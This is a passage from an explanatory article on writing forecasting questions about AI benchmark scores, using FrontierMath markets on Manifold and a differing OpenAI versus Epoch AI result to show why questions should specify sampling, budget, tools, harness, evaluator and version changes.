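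In a separate prediction market, the choice of evaluator affected when the question resolved. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any fully automated method and resolved to yes when OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini in January 2025. Epoch AI measured only 11% for the same model. Under Epoch AI's tests, the question would still have resolved to yes by the end of the year, but one with an earlier deadline could have resolved to no.

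### What a question should specify

AI Digest's survey for 2026 has a more detailed rule for calculating the human cost limit, and the rule appears in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* Suppose four questions would cost $100, $200, $400 and $1,000 for people to solve, and an AI system solves two of them. The organisers add the costs of the two cheapest questions, then allow $200, the higher of those two costs, for each unsolved question. The system may spend up to $700 in total.

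The rule also covers new versions of the benchmark and evaluations completed after the deadline, and names Eli Lifland as the final judge. But it relies on the "highest reported accuracy" without specifying whose tests take priority if a developer and Epoch AI report different scores.

A forecasting question should specify:

- **Sampling and selection.** State how many answers the system may generate and submit, and whether voting or a learned selector counts. "No pass@k" leaves both unclear. The rule on training data should cover the selector as well as the model.
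- **Budget.** Set a limit in tokens or dollars per question, or state that there is none. A dollar limit needs a date for the prices.
- **Tools.** List what the system may use, including calculators, code and internet access, in the question itself.
- **Harness.** Name the harness and version, or allow any. If any harness is eligible, state whether that includes ones built for the benchmark.
- **Evaluator.** Name whose result counts and use the same source for the starting score. In November 2025, Bayesian, who runs markets on Manifold, had still not decided whether Epoch AI's test or the highest reported score would settle a question about the best AI system.
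- **Changes.** Decide in advance whether a new protocol or benchmark version counts. If the old test is no longer available, the question could resolve on its last valid score, use a linked score from a named method, or be cancelled.
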